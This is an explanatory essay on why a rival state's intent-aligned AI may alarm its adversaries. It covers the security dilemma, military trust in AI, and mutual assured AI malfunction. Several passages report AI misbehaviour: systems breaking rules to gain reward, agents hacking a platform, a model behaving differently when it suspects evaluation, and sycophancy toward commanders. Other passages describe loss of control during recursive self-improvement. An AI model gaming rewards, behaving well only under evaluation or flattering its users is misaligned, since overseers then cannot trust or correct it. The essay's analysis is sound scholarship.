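# Why a rival state's AI, aligned to its own government, does not reassure its adversaries

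## What it means for a state's AI to be aligned, and why rivals might not welcome it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most writing on the subject treats failure as the danger, because a system that misreads its instructions or acquires aims nobody gave it could do great harm, and more as it becomes more capable. But governments also regard AI as a source of national power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as one sign that many Americans already believe a race with China is under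 way. A government that won such a race with a well-aligned system would have a powerful tool that follows its orders. Scholars of AI and of international relations disagree about whether its adversaries should find that reassuring.

Suppose State X announces that its most powerful AI system now reliably does what X's government wants. The leaders of State Y, an adversary with somewhat weaker systems, must decide whether to relax. If the announcement is true and Y believes it, Y can worry less that X's system will act outside its government's control and damage Y by accident. But Y still does not know what X's government will ask the system to do.

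No state could honestly make this announcement about a very powerful system today. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers reward an AI system in training for what it does but largely do not know why it does it, so its behaviour may change outside the training environment. They add that some current systems knowingly break rules to gain reward, and cite reports of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

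### Aligned with whom, and with what

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the narrowest and most useful definition of alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He proposed that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property *intent alignment* in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021). The operator is the system's *principal*, meaning the person, office or body whose wishes the system exists to carry out. In the case above, the principal is X's government, though "the government" may mean a president, a ministry or a general staff.

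Christiano's definition concerns an AI's motives, not its abilities. He compares the system to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. If the assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned system may also overlook a side effect, misjudge a moral question, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. X's announcement therefore claims more than intent alignment, because "reliably does" also implies competence. If X's AI had only good intentions, Y would still have accidents to fear. Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to have a motive, and he finds the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic. That phrase can hardly be clearer when H is a government with factions.

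Nothing in the definition requires the principal's wishes to be good. The philosopher Iason Gabriel separated several goals that people run together under the word "alignment". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things with which a system might align:

- the principal's literal instructions;
- the principal's expressed intentions;
- the preferences that the principal's behaviour reveals;
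- the preferences the principal would have if rational and informed;
- the principal's objective interests;
- moral values, as an individual or a society defines them.

Intent alignment is close to the second item. Gabriel points out that a principal may intend harm, and that better information would not fix this, because a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt others. This is the difficulty for Y, because a system with perfect intent alignment would help X's government blockade Y's coast as faithfully as it would help defend X's.

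Whether Y would be safer if X's system followed moral values instead of orders depends on whose values those are. A system aligned with the shared moral beliefs of X's people would refuse some of the orders that a cruel government might give. But Gabriel warns that even decent domestic principles do not guarantee agreement between societies, since morally motivated people often conflict because they disagree about what is right. If nearly everyone in X sincerely believes that a border province rightfully belongs to X, a system that shares X's values will help X take it.

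An AI aligned with law would refuse an order that X's constitution forbids, but domestic law may permit much that Y fears. International law offers more common ground, and Gabriel considers human rights the most promising candidate for principles that different cultures could endorse for their own reasons. He also notes that human rights doctrine mainly governs how states treat individuals, so nobody has worked out how it should guide an artificial agent. An AI aligned with human rights would protect Y's citizens from some abuses but might do little for Y's independence.

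The remaining possibility is an AI aligned with humanity at large. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are unlikely to ask for one and expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests. So if X announces that its AI is aligned, Y should probably assume this means aligned with X.

Control needs separate terms from alignment, because people can restrain a system whose aims they do not share. Christiano's example is putting an AI in a secure box, which manages a difference in preferences without removing it. A *controllable AI* is a system that its authorised operators can direct, correct and stop. It may still act for long periods without step-by-step supervision, like a drone that patrols alone but returns when its commander recalls it. An *uncontrolled AI* pursues its ends in ways that its own state can no longer steer or stop. An autonomous weapon is not necessarily uncontrolled,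 since it may be entirely obedient.

### The security dilemma

Y can be uneasy even if X is not wicked. The political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each fears attack and acquires power to be safe. The others see that power, feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason for alarm. Herz called the result a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

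Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) turned this observation into a theory of when the circle is strong and when it is weak. Bars on a householder's windows alarm only burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* takes the lesson of Jervis's article to be that states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. X's motive for its alignment work might be as innocent as the householder's, but the work could still give X something that threatens other states, as Britain's navy did.

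The security dilemma is more severe when misplaced trust would do a state more harm. Jervis illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, a parable from Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and eat well, but each may leave to chase a rabbit if he suspects that another will do so first. A hunter who would starve without his dinner tends to defect even when he likes venison and trusts his companions, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do. States differ in the same way. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took a relaxed view of upheavals abroad that Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, felt it had to suppress.

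Jervis's theory depends mostly on two further variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. The second is whether an observer can distinguish an offensive posture from a defensive one. Fortresses and fixed guns can only defend territory, whereas tanks can attack or defend. Jervis combines the two variables into four situations.

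| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous. States content with what they have must arm as aggressors do, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it, comes close. | The dilemma persists, but arms add more to their owner's security than they take from others. Jervis thinks most of history resembles this. |
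| Offensive and defensive postures differ visibly | The dilemma need not operate, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can choose different weapons from aggressors and receive some warning. | Doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy, and conquest is hard. Nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines nobody can find come close. |

Jervis's categories predate the question of powerful, intent-aligned AI, but they suggest that such a system would make it hard for X and Y to distinguish offense from defense. A general-purpose system that does what its principal wants will patch X's computer networks or break into Y's, as X directs, using the same hardware. An outside observer therefore cannot infer X's purpose from the fact that X owns the system. That places the two states in the top row of the table unless X can somehow make the limits on the system visible.

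The evidence on the other variable is much thinner. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for example by helping to invent new biological weapons, and that others fear it could locate an adversary's missile submarines. Jervis's doubly stable nuclear world depends on missile submarines, because their missiles can punish an attack but are poor at destroying the other side's missiles at sea. He also considered a world in which submarine hunting had become very effective, and classed it with the situations in which attack has the advantage. He thought this unlikely to occur, but an AI system good enough at finding submarines would bring it about.

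### Why good intentions do not settle the matter

Y might try to avoid the problem by judging X's intentions directly, as some diplomats proposed between the two world wars. The French foreign minister argued that if every weapon could serve for attack or defence, the only test was the intentions of the country holding it.

States' intentions are hard to see, and revealing them can be risky. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering their own security only when offence and defence are distinct and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, for instance, peaceful and aggressive states alike acquire defensive forces, so a state has to make large concessions to reveal much about its motives.

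Even an accurate judgment of a state's intentions goes out of date. As Jervis observes, leaders who sincerely support the existing order cannot bind their successors and may change their own minds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways powerful AI makes this problem worse. In the *type shift* problem, X's character may change, because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance changes the people already there. A signal that would convince Y if X's character were fixed may then fail. In the *power shift* problem, X's circumstances change, and its behavior while other states can still hurt it is poor evidence of how it would behave once they cannot.

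Intent alignment makes the weakness worse in one respect. It ties the system's conduct to the wishes of X's government, and Y can neither observe those wishes well nor expect them to last. Unless it was designed otherwise, a system that faithfully served a cautious cabinet this year would serve a reckless one just as faithfully after the next election or coup.

### How much could X gain?

The stakes are much higher if the AI is a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists believe that the first state to have one would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. If they are right, Y would lose its sovereignty if it misplaced its trust, which in Jervis's terms would make it the starving hunter.

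Strategists dispute whether AI could give a state a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects the arguments that it could, starting with novel weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that might completely disable an enemy's means of retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of this view, has written that a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. The argument depends on the possibility that AI systems can design better AI systems, a feedback loop that may widen a small lead very fast.

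Sceptics dispute different steps in this argument. The political scientist James Fearon, as summarised by Rendall and colleagues, argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival equipped with today's systems, but doubt that it would overwhelm one whose systems were only slightly behind. They are unsure whether each round of self-improvement would yield as much as the last. Patell and Guest add that X would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. A nuclear-armed Y needs only a few surviving warheads to thwart X, so the burden of proof seems to lie with those who expect X to gain the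 advantage.

Y's leaders may act before they have the proof. Patell and Guest stress that merely perceiving a severe threat could tempt a state into preventive action, meaning sabotage or war now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. X's announcement could feed that perception, since Y would learn from it that X will be able to use whatever power the system provides.

Writers who have taken up Y's problem defend five positions, which differ over what Y should fear most and what X could do about it:

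- An obedient AI makes a hostile state more dangerous, because its government can rely on the system to carry out hostile plans.
- Y may sabotage X's bid for AI dominance whether or not X would keep control of the result, which is the reasoning behind *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a proposal to deter such bids by the threat of sabotage.
- Y should want X's AI to be controllable, since Y can deter or bargain with a rival government and may be able to do neither with a system that nobody steers.
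- An AI system able to refuse certain orders from its own government could reassure Y where an obedient one would not.
- Aligned AI could make X's promises believable, because X could entrust the keeping of a promise to a system that would hold to it.

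## The view that an obedient AI makes a rival state more dangerous

Suppose X has an AI system that could plan a blockade of Y's coast, but X's admirals do not trust it. They let it summarise weather reports but keep it off the network that carries orders to the fleet, so Y has little to fear from it. Then X's engineers make progress on intent alignment, and the admirals connect the system to that network. Y now faces a more dangerous navy, although the AI is no more capable than before. On this view, success at alignment is a military gain, and Y should treat X's announcement of it much like news of a better missile.

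### Trust limits what an AI may do

The argument starts from the restrictions that armed forces place on powerful tools they do not fully trust. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes these restrictions. Agencies limit the data that analysis systems can read, deny planning systems the authority to carry out their own plans, and confine systems that assist with cyber operations to isolated environments under human supervision. As the systems improve, agencies give up more by restricting them. A system capable of sophisticated cyber operations, for instance, would be most effective with direct access to the open internet. CNAS expects AI to reach thresholds at which wider access and authority would bring substantial advantages, if operators had confidence in its alignment.

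Until recently, AI systems could not reliably analyse complex intelligence or run a cyber campaign alone, so it hardly mattered whether anyone trusted them to. As capability improves, CNAS expects trust to become the "binding constraint", the limit that decides how much a force can use AI. The advantage would then go to whichever country can field systems it can rely on.

Ordinary testing may not supply that trust. In 1991 a timing error in an American Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error in conventional software, but not in a neural network. A misaligned system may also pass every test and misbehave only when circumstances change, as they constantly do in war. Greater capability makes this worse, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may only get better at finding them. A careful commander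 therefore has no reason to give a misaligned system more authority just because it has become more capable.

But commanders act on their confidence in a system, and that confidence may be mistaken. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with under 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic inhibited the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. X's admirals might therefore give broad access to a system that merely tests well, and Y would then face an AI that X's government might not control.

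### An invented example

This example, with made-up numbers, shows how alignment can add military power while capability stays fixed. X's naval headquarters has 1,000 tasks a month that its AI can do as well as a good staff officer when it pursues the goal its operators intend. It pursues some other goal on a small fraction of tasks, called the failure rate. Each task the AI takes over saves the staff one unit of effort. The commander hands over a task only if the expected loss from failure, which is the failure rate times the loss from one failure, is less than that unit.

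| Task | Number a month | Cost of one failure | The AI gets the task when it fails less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising public reports | 400 | 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Analysing secret intelligence | 300 | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Planning on the command network | 200 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Live operations against Y's networks | 100 | 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the AI handles only the public reports, which are 40 per cent of the work. At 1 in 1,000 its share rises to 70 per cent, at 1 in 10,000 to 90 per cent, and at 1 in 100,000 it does all the work. After subtracting the expected cost of failures, the monthly saving rises from 320 units to about 975.

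The improvement in alignment benefits Y in one way, since the expected number of failures falls from four a month to one every hundred months. But the AI now also attacks Y's networks, a task the commander had kept for human operators because a mistake there would be the most serious, so the rival can do Y more harm.

### People can refuse orders

A government that wants to coerce another country needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them may resist. A pilot may refuse to bomb a city, and an official may delay or leak an unlawful order. An AI that obeys X's government would do none of these things. Obedient machines could also help a ruler seize power at home, but Y's concern is that X could attack it without having to persuade X's own soldiers to fight.

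The evidence that refusal restrains governments is mostly anecdotal. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, mentions two people who refused to fire nuclear weapons when protocol told them to. He does not name them, but probably means Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who reportedly opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov doubted a computer rather than defying an order, and a competent AI might have doubted it too. Herd does not want to rely on conscience, because soldiers also do terrible things fairly often.

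In a more recent case, China's defence ministry announced investigations in January 2026 of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the armed forces with substantial operational experience. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that some analysts think the two had clashed with Xi Jinping over the pace of military modernisation. It also cites Joel Wuthnow's warning that the commanders who arrive in the late 2020s will have less standing to push back against Xi's optimism about war. Xi has weakened this check on his decisions without using AI. But a purge makes an army less competent, and Lim suspects that Xi hopes AI will make up for the loss. If it could, a leader could remove officers who might object with less damage to the army.

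Alignment matters here only for work that requires judgement. Cruise missiles don't need to be aligned because they can't refuse an order. An intent-aligned AI would replace people such as analysts and planners, who are also in a good position to notice that an order is wrong.

### Why obedience tells Y nothing about X's intentions

In Jervis's terms, an obedient AI does not help Y tell an aggressor from a peaceful state, because both want obedience. Suppose Y thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that X is planning an attack. If either kind of government would announce that its AI is aligned, the announcement should not change Y's estimate. But Y should raise its estimate of the damage an attack would do. If that rises from 100 units to 150, Y's expected loss rises from 30 to 45, although Y has learned nothing bad about X's character.

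X might reveal more by how it uses the system. A government that connected its AI only to coastal defences would look less threatening than one that gave it control of the fleet. But Y can rarely see those connections, and X could change them quickly.

Chinese officials have expressed a similar fear about American AI. In March 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry about reports that the US military was demanding unrestricted use of companies' models. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against "using AI as a tool to violate the sovereignty of other nations". His answer, which China's Ministry of National Defense (2026) published as *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, also warned of "technological runaway" and invoked *The Terminator*, which suggests that a government can fear both that a rival's AI will obey its makers and that it will escape their control.

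### Herd's argument that solving alignment could still end in disaster

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, takes the worry much further. He thinks people probably can make AI do what its principal wants, and was unsure whether to go on helping until he had thought through the consequences. His argument has five steps:

1. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably take orders. The people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average. Herd also thinks an AI that follows instructions is easier to build than one that pursues good values, partly because its operators can correct it.
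2. Its owners will probably not stop others from building AGI. Alignment researchers call such an intervention a *pivotal act*. If AI improves gradually, the act would require sabotaging rival projects by hacking and then monitoring everyone, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war.
3. AGI therefore spreads to more and more owners, and the systems become able to improve themselves without human help.
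4. Whoever attacks first probably wins. An owner could tell its AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, grow more intelligent and strike when it has a weapon that will work. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players play only once, in which each does better by betraying the others even though all would be better off if nobody did.
5. The most ruthless owner attacks first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. Humanity dies out or lives under a permanent dictatorship.

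Herd later revised the second step. After two days of discussion, he expected the first owners of AGI to attempt a pivotal act before it spread, even at considerable risk. That would do little to reassure Y, whose AI projects would be among the targets.

One reader objected in the comments under the post that the second and fourth steps contradict each other. The reader argued that if the first attacker wins, it has stopped everyone else from building AGI, so a pivotal act cannot be very hard. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. Cautious owners might put it off, and the worst owner might be the one to carry it out.

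Others argued that attackers would not have the advantage, because defenders would also have AGI, probably with far more resources behind it. Herd answered that an attacker who hides can grow without anyone responding, and that ruthless owners will start growing sooner. He also said that it is easy to release a lot of energy at a target and very hard to build anything that withstands a nuclear weapon. But he conceded that the balance between attack and defense is unknown. His argument depends heavily on attackers having the advantage, and he supports that premise with plausible reasoning but little evidence.

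Another reader objected that almost all real games are repeated. The reader argued that most AGI owners would want to survive, and that together they would outnumber any aggressor and could watch for one. Herd thought an AGI that can invent and manufacture everything it needs would no longer need allies, so its owner could betray everyone and expect to prosper. He thought the peaceful majority could survive only with pervasive surveillance. But he granted that more armed parties might strengthen deterrence, and that restoring mutually assured destruction could be a workable strategy.

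Another suggestion was that obedient AIs would give their owners good advice. If a race to strike first would ruin everyone and cooperation would have better results, a superintelligent adviser should point this out. Herd agreed that it would, but was not sure that cooperation really would have better results.

Herd was less pessimistic than his title suggests about a world where a few governments control a handful of superintelligences. He thought humanity could survive in such a world, though not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to coordinate. X and Y would be in this situation at first. Herd's worst case requires AGI to spread much further, eventually to "teenagers and other malcontents".

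### Do armed forces really wait for alignment?

Self-replicating factories are still hypothetical, but the claim that governments' trust in AI limits their military use of it can be compared with what they are doing now. The United States does not appear to be waiting until it fully trusts AI. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and officials who refuse its AI office's requests for data must justify the refusal within seven days. It also ordered contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI, which is relevant to its 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic.

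The department blames slow adoption on restrictions on data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting and hiring. Better alignment would not fix most of these. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. So access was widening well before anyone could show that the models were aligned.

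CNAS quotes the same sentence about imperfect alignment, calls the urgency appropriate, and still expects alignment to matter more with time. These views are consistent because CNAS is forecasting what will limit systems that act with broad authority, while the May agreements cover only combining data and supporting human decisions. Testing and certification are also partly how a force learns whether to trust a system, so one of the department's blockers may itself be the alignment problem.

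In the invented example, if X's headquarters ignored the risk and gave its AI all 1,000 tasks at a failure rate of 1 in 100, there would be about one failure a month in live operations, at a cost of 20,000 units. Better alignment would then give the AI no new tasks, but more of its operations would succeed, so Y would still face a stronger opponent.

### What Chinese military writers say

Some evidence suggests that a lack of trust limits how far China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) will use AI. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a report from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, which concluded that the PLA wanted to be the first to use generative AI more comprehensively on the battlefield but would not do so "until they can fully trust the technology". The PLA has continued to seek AI tools in the meantime. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in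 PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens of procurement documents, issued within six months in 2025, for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of earlier PLA requests related to command, intelligence and targeting. These documents show what the army wants to buy, but not how much authority it would give the systems.

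The PLA's published position is that a human must decide. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) covers a New Year's Eve article in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, in which the writers preferred a model where humans plan and AI executes. Lim ran a keyword search on more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles asserting that commanders keep final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so writers make the point about as often as before when they discuss the subject. Lim cautions that an official newspaper shows what the institution has authorised, not what officers privately believe.

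The newspaper's writers reason that only a human commander can bear the responsibility of war. This is a problem for the view that alignment is what holds the army back, because even a perfectly aligned AI could not bear that responsibility. A PLA that kept to this principle would not let AI make the final decision however well it behaved, though it might let an aligned system prepare and carry out much more of the work. Lim also doubts that the principle will survive, because Xi has removed many of the experienced commanders on whom it depends.

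Chinese writers also worry about a kind of false obedience, AI's tendency to agree with its users. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that a *PLA Daily* article called this tendency a "severe threat" because it could confirm what a commander already believes. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) presents similar research by Jonathan Kwik on military AI assistants. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, sees a related risk that models built to conform with Communist Party ideology could make Chinese intelligence analysis less objective.

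A system that flatters its commander is not intent-aligned in Christiano's sense, since the commander presumably wants to know the truth. Fixing the flattery would hurt Y by giving X's generals better plans, but it would also help Y by making them less likely to start a war they wrongly expect to win easily.

### Other limits, and gains that only prevent accidents

Some obstacles would remain even if alignment were perfect. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that Chinese defence experts worried about whether AI can be trusted, but also about network security, wartime communications, sensors and military data. Lim adds that officers who fear a purge may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI decision-support tools would then work from their false reports. He found well over a hundred *PLA Daily* articles that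 discuss AI and data integrity together, but none that connects data integrity to the purges.

American military writers also look beyond alignment. In *Trust But Verify*, Perry, a US Air Force officer, proposes judging language models by their character, competence and control, which makes alignment at most part of what earns trust. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, wants the military to shift its focus from the model's reliability to how well people and AI think together as a team. Progress on civilian AI may also not transfer easily to military use. CNAS points out that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require secrecy, deception and force, so X could have a well-behaved commercial chatbot and still lack an AI its admirals could use.

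Alignment gains may also mostly prevent accidents. In the invented example, cutting the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,900 nearly halves the AI's failures but leaves it with the same 700 tasks, so Y is no worse off. A real headquarters has many more kinds of task, so most improvements would probably make the AI reliable enough to be given some additional ones. How many depends on how much risk commanders accept, and the evidence on that is largely policy statements and newspaper articles.

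X's government could forbid its AI to conduct live operations, which in the example would hold its share at 90 per cent however low the failure rate fell. This rule should give Y some comfort. But if the AI were unaligned, X would have its own reason to keep the rule, because breaking it would be dangerous for X. Once the AI is aligned, only X's policy prevents live operations, and X could change that policy with a single order.

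## The view that sabotage is justified whether or not the rival keeps control

If an aligned AI would make X's forces more dangerous, Y may try to stop X from finishing it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, expect great powers to do this. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which gives every state a reason to hold back.

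### Two ways for Y to lose

If X builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, Y is at X's mercy, and if X loses control of it, every state is in danger, including X. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, concluded in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that because either outcome endangers X's rivals, they would probably threaten or carry out preventive sabotage.

Alignment therefore does not exempt X's project from sabotage. Better alignment makes X more likely to keep control, but Y loses in that case too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y would lose 80 units if X had an obedient superintelligence and 100 if X had an uncontrolled one. Sabotage would work, but Y would expect to lose 40 units because of the risk of retaliation. If X has an even chance of keeping control, Y expects to lose 90 units by waiting. If X's engineers raise that chance to 95 per cent, Y still expects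 to lose 81, about twice its expected loss from sabotage.

The argument requires each of the two outcomes to be worse for Y than the consequences of an attack, but they need not be equally bad. If Y would lose only 30 units from an obedient superintelligence, the same progress on alignment would cut its expected loss from 65 to 33.5, and Y should leave the project alone. So the case for ignoring alignment depends on how much Y would lose if its rival stayed in control.

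Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja think a state would suffer enormously even if its rival kept control of a superintelligent AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), they explain that the main danger is the rival's ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, more than any one weapon. They consider other military disadvantages serious but bearable. They add that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use the system only for peaceful purposes. Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that, from Beijing's point of view, American dominance would be as bad as a misaligned American system that disempowered both countries.

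The gap in capability matters more than the gap in time, and the two need not match. The United States and China seemed to be only months apart in 2025, and critics asked how either could get far enough ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become overwhelming through an *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

X also seems most likely to lose control during a recursion, since the AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors with very little human supervision. Starting with an aligned system would protect X only partly, because there would be many chances to build an unaligned successor by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja think even X's allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

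### How the regime would work

A recursion is the proposal's main red line because of its danger, and it is the activity that would most clearly justify sabotage. Y would watch X's laboratories for signs that a large number of AI systems were building the next generation without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not tell X what to avoid.

If Y saw X approaching the line, Y would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and protests, moving to covert interference and cyberattacks, and using open military force against AI facilities only as the last step. Escalating slowly gives both governments time to negotiate and, if talks have failed to make Y's limit clear, lets Y show it through its actions.

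The regime needs transparency because the same kind of data centre can run a consumer chatbot or an autonomous research programme, and Y might attack the wrong one. X would therefore let its rivals see enough to tell which it is running. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals could verify where hardware is located and use AI to help inspect data centres, and that these checks could eventually supplement spying. States would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

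X would also have to leave its project open to attack. The proposal advises states against hardening their AI facilities in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that hardens its project, rejects demands for transparency and continues despite milder sabotage would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

That inference looks weak, at least where hardening is the main evidence. In Jervis's terms, a reinforced data centre resembles a fortress, since it protects X's project without attacking anyone. A peaceful X that expects sabotage has as much reason to build one as an aggressive X does. Y might treat the hardening as proof of bad intentions when X did it only because Y had threatened to attack, which is the security dilemma again. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that X's refusal to negotiate is better evidence than hardening,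 but a frightened government might also refuse inspections that could help Y choose targets.

### What changes when retaliation becomes prevention

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Neither attacks, because the victim would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state acts before it suffers any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

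| | Nuclear mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival's AI project succeeds |
| What the action does | Punishes the attacker | Delays or ruins the project |
| What a state has to see | Incoming missiles | Progress inside a rival's laboratories |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each country's population | Each country's AI projects |
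| How a rival might escape | Destroy the other side's missiles first, or shoot them down | Hide, harden or disperse its computing |

Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: an unmistakable trigger, clear warning, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it meets the other three: that a state can still strike back after an attack, that its strike will succeed, and that nobody will lose control of the weapons.

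Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these tests apply only to retaliation. Y doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike if it intends to act before X has a superintelligence. X also doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of sabotage by somebody may be enough to deter it. They seem right about attribution and surviving a first strike, but Y still has to see the project and succeed in breaking it. A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, granted that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than MAD.

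Acting early also makes sabotage harder to justify. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance. They expect people to come to accept sabotage as governments understand the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

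The case for sabotage is strongest if X is likely to lose control of its AI. Y could then claim self-defence whatever X's motives, much as a town might stop its neighbour from building a dam that will probably burst. If X would keep control, Y has to justify an attack by what X's government might later order. X may want superintelligence in order to dominate Y, but it may also be racing because it fears that Y will build it first. Alignment therefore weakens the best justification for sabotage, even if Y's incentive to commit it remains almost as strong.

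### Whether states would do it, and whether they should

Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that states will behave this way and that they should try to make the arrangement stable. Delaney separates the two claims. *Descriptive MAIM* is the prediction that the United States will not develop superintelligence unilaterally, because Chinese threats or attacks will prevent it. *Normative MAIM* is the recommendation that the two countries raise their AI capabilities slowly and safely together while the threat of sabotage continues. Delaney treats the United States as the leader for simplicity, but the same reasoning applies if the roles are reversed or if the rival is Russia, which may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete.

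He breaks the prediction into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

- China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally (about 70 per cent).
- China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

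Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down, which is how a war might start. Delaney does not give this second number, but by his estimates, once China has acted, the peaceful result is only modestly more likely than the dangerous one.

The estimate probably leaves out some cases in which deterrence works best. If the United States slowed down because it feared sabotage, no attack would delay anything, and the second premise as Delaney defines it would be false. Yet advocates of MAIM most want a threat that works without an attack. Delaney recognises that the prospect of sabotage may persuade Washington not to race, but he leaves this effect out of his multiplication.

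He also gives reasons for his doubt. Scepticism that today's language models will scale to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States, so Beijing might not see the danger. It might believe that it can keep up by copying or stealing American models. It might trust its nuclear arsenal to survive, since a state can isolate its nuclear command system from outside networks. Washington, in turn, might dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

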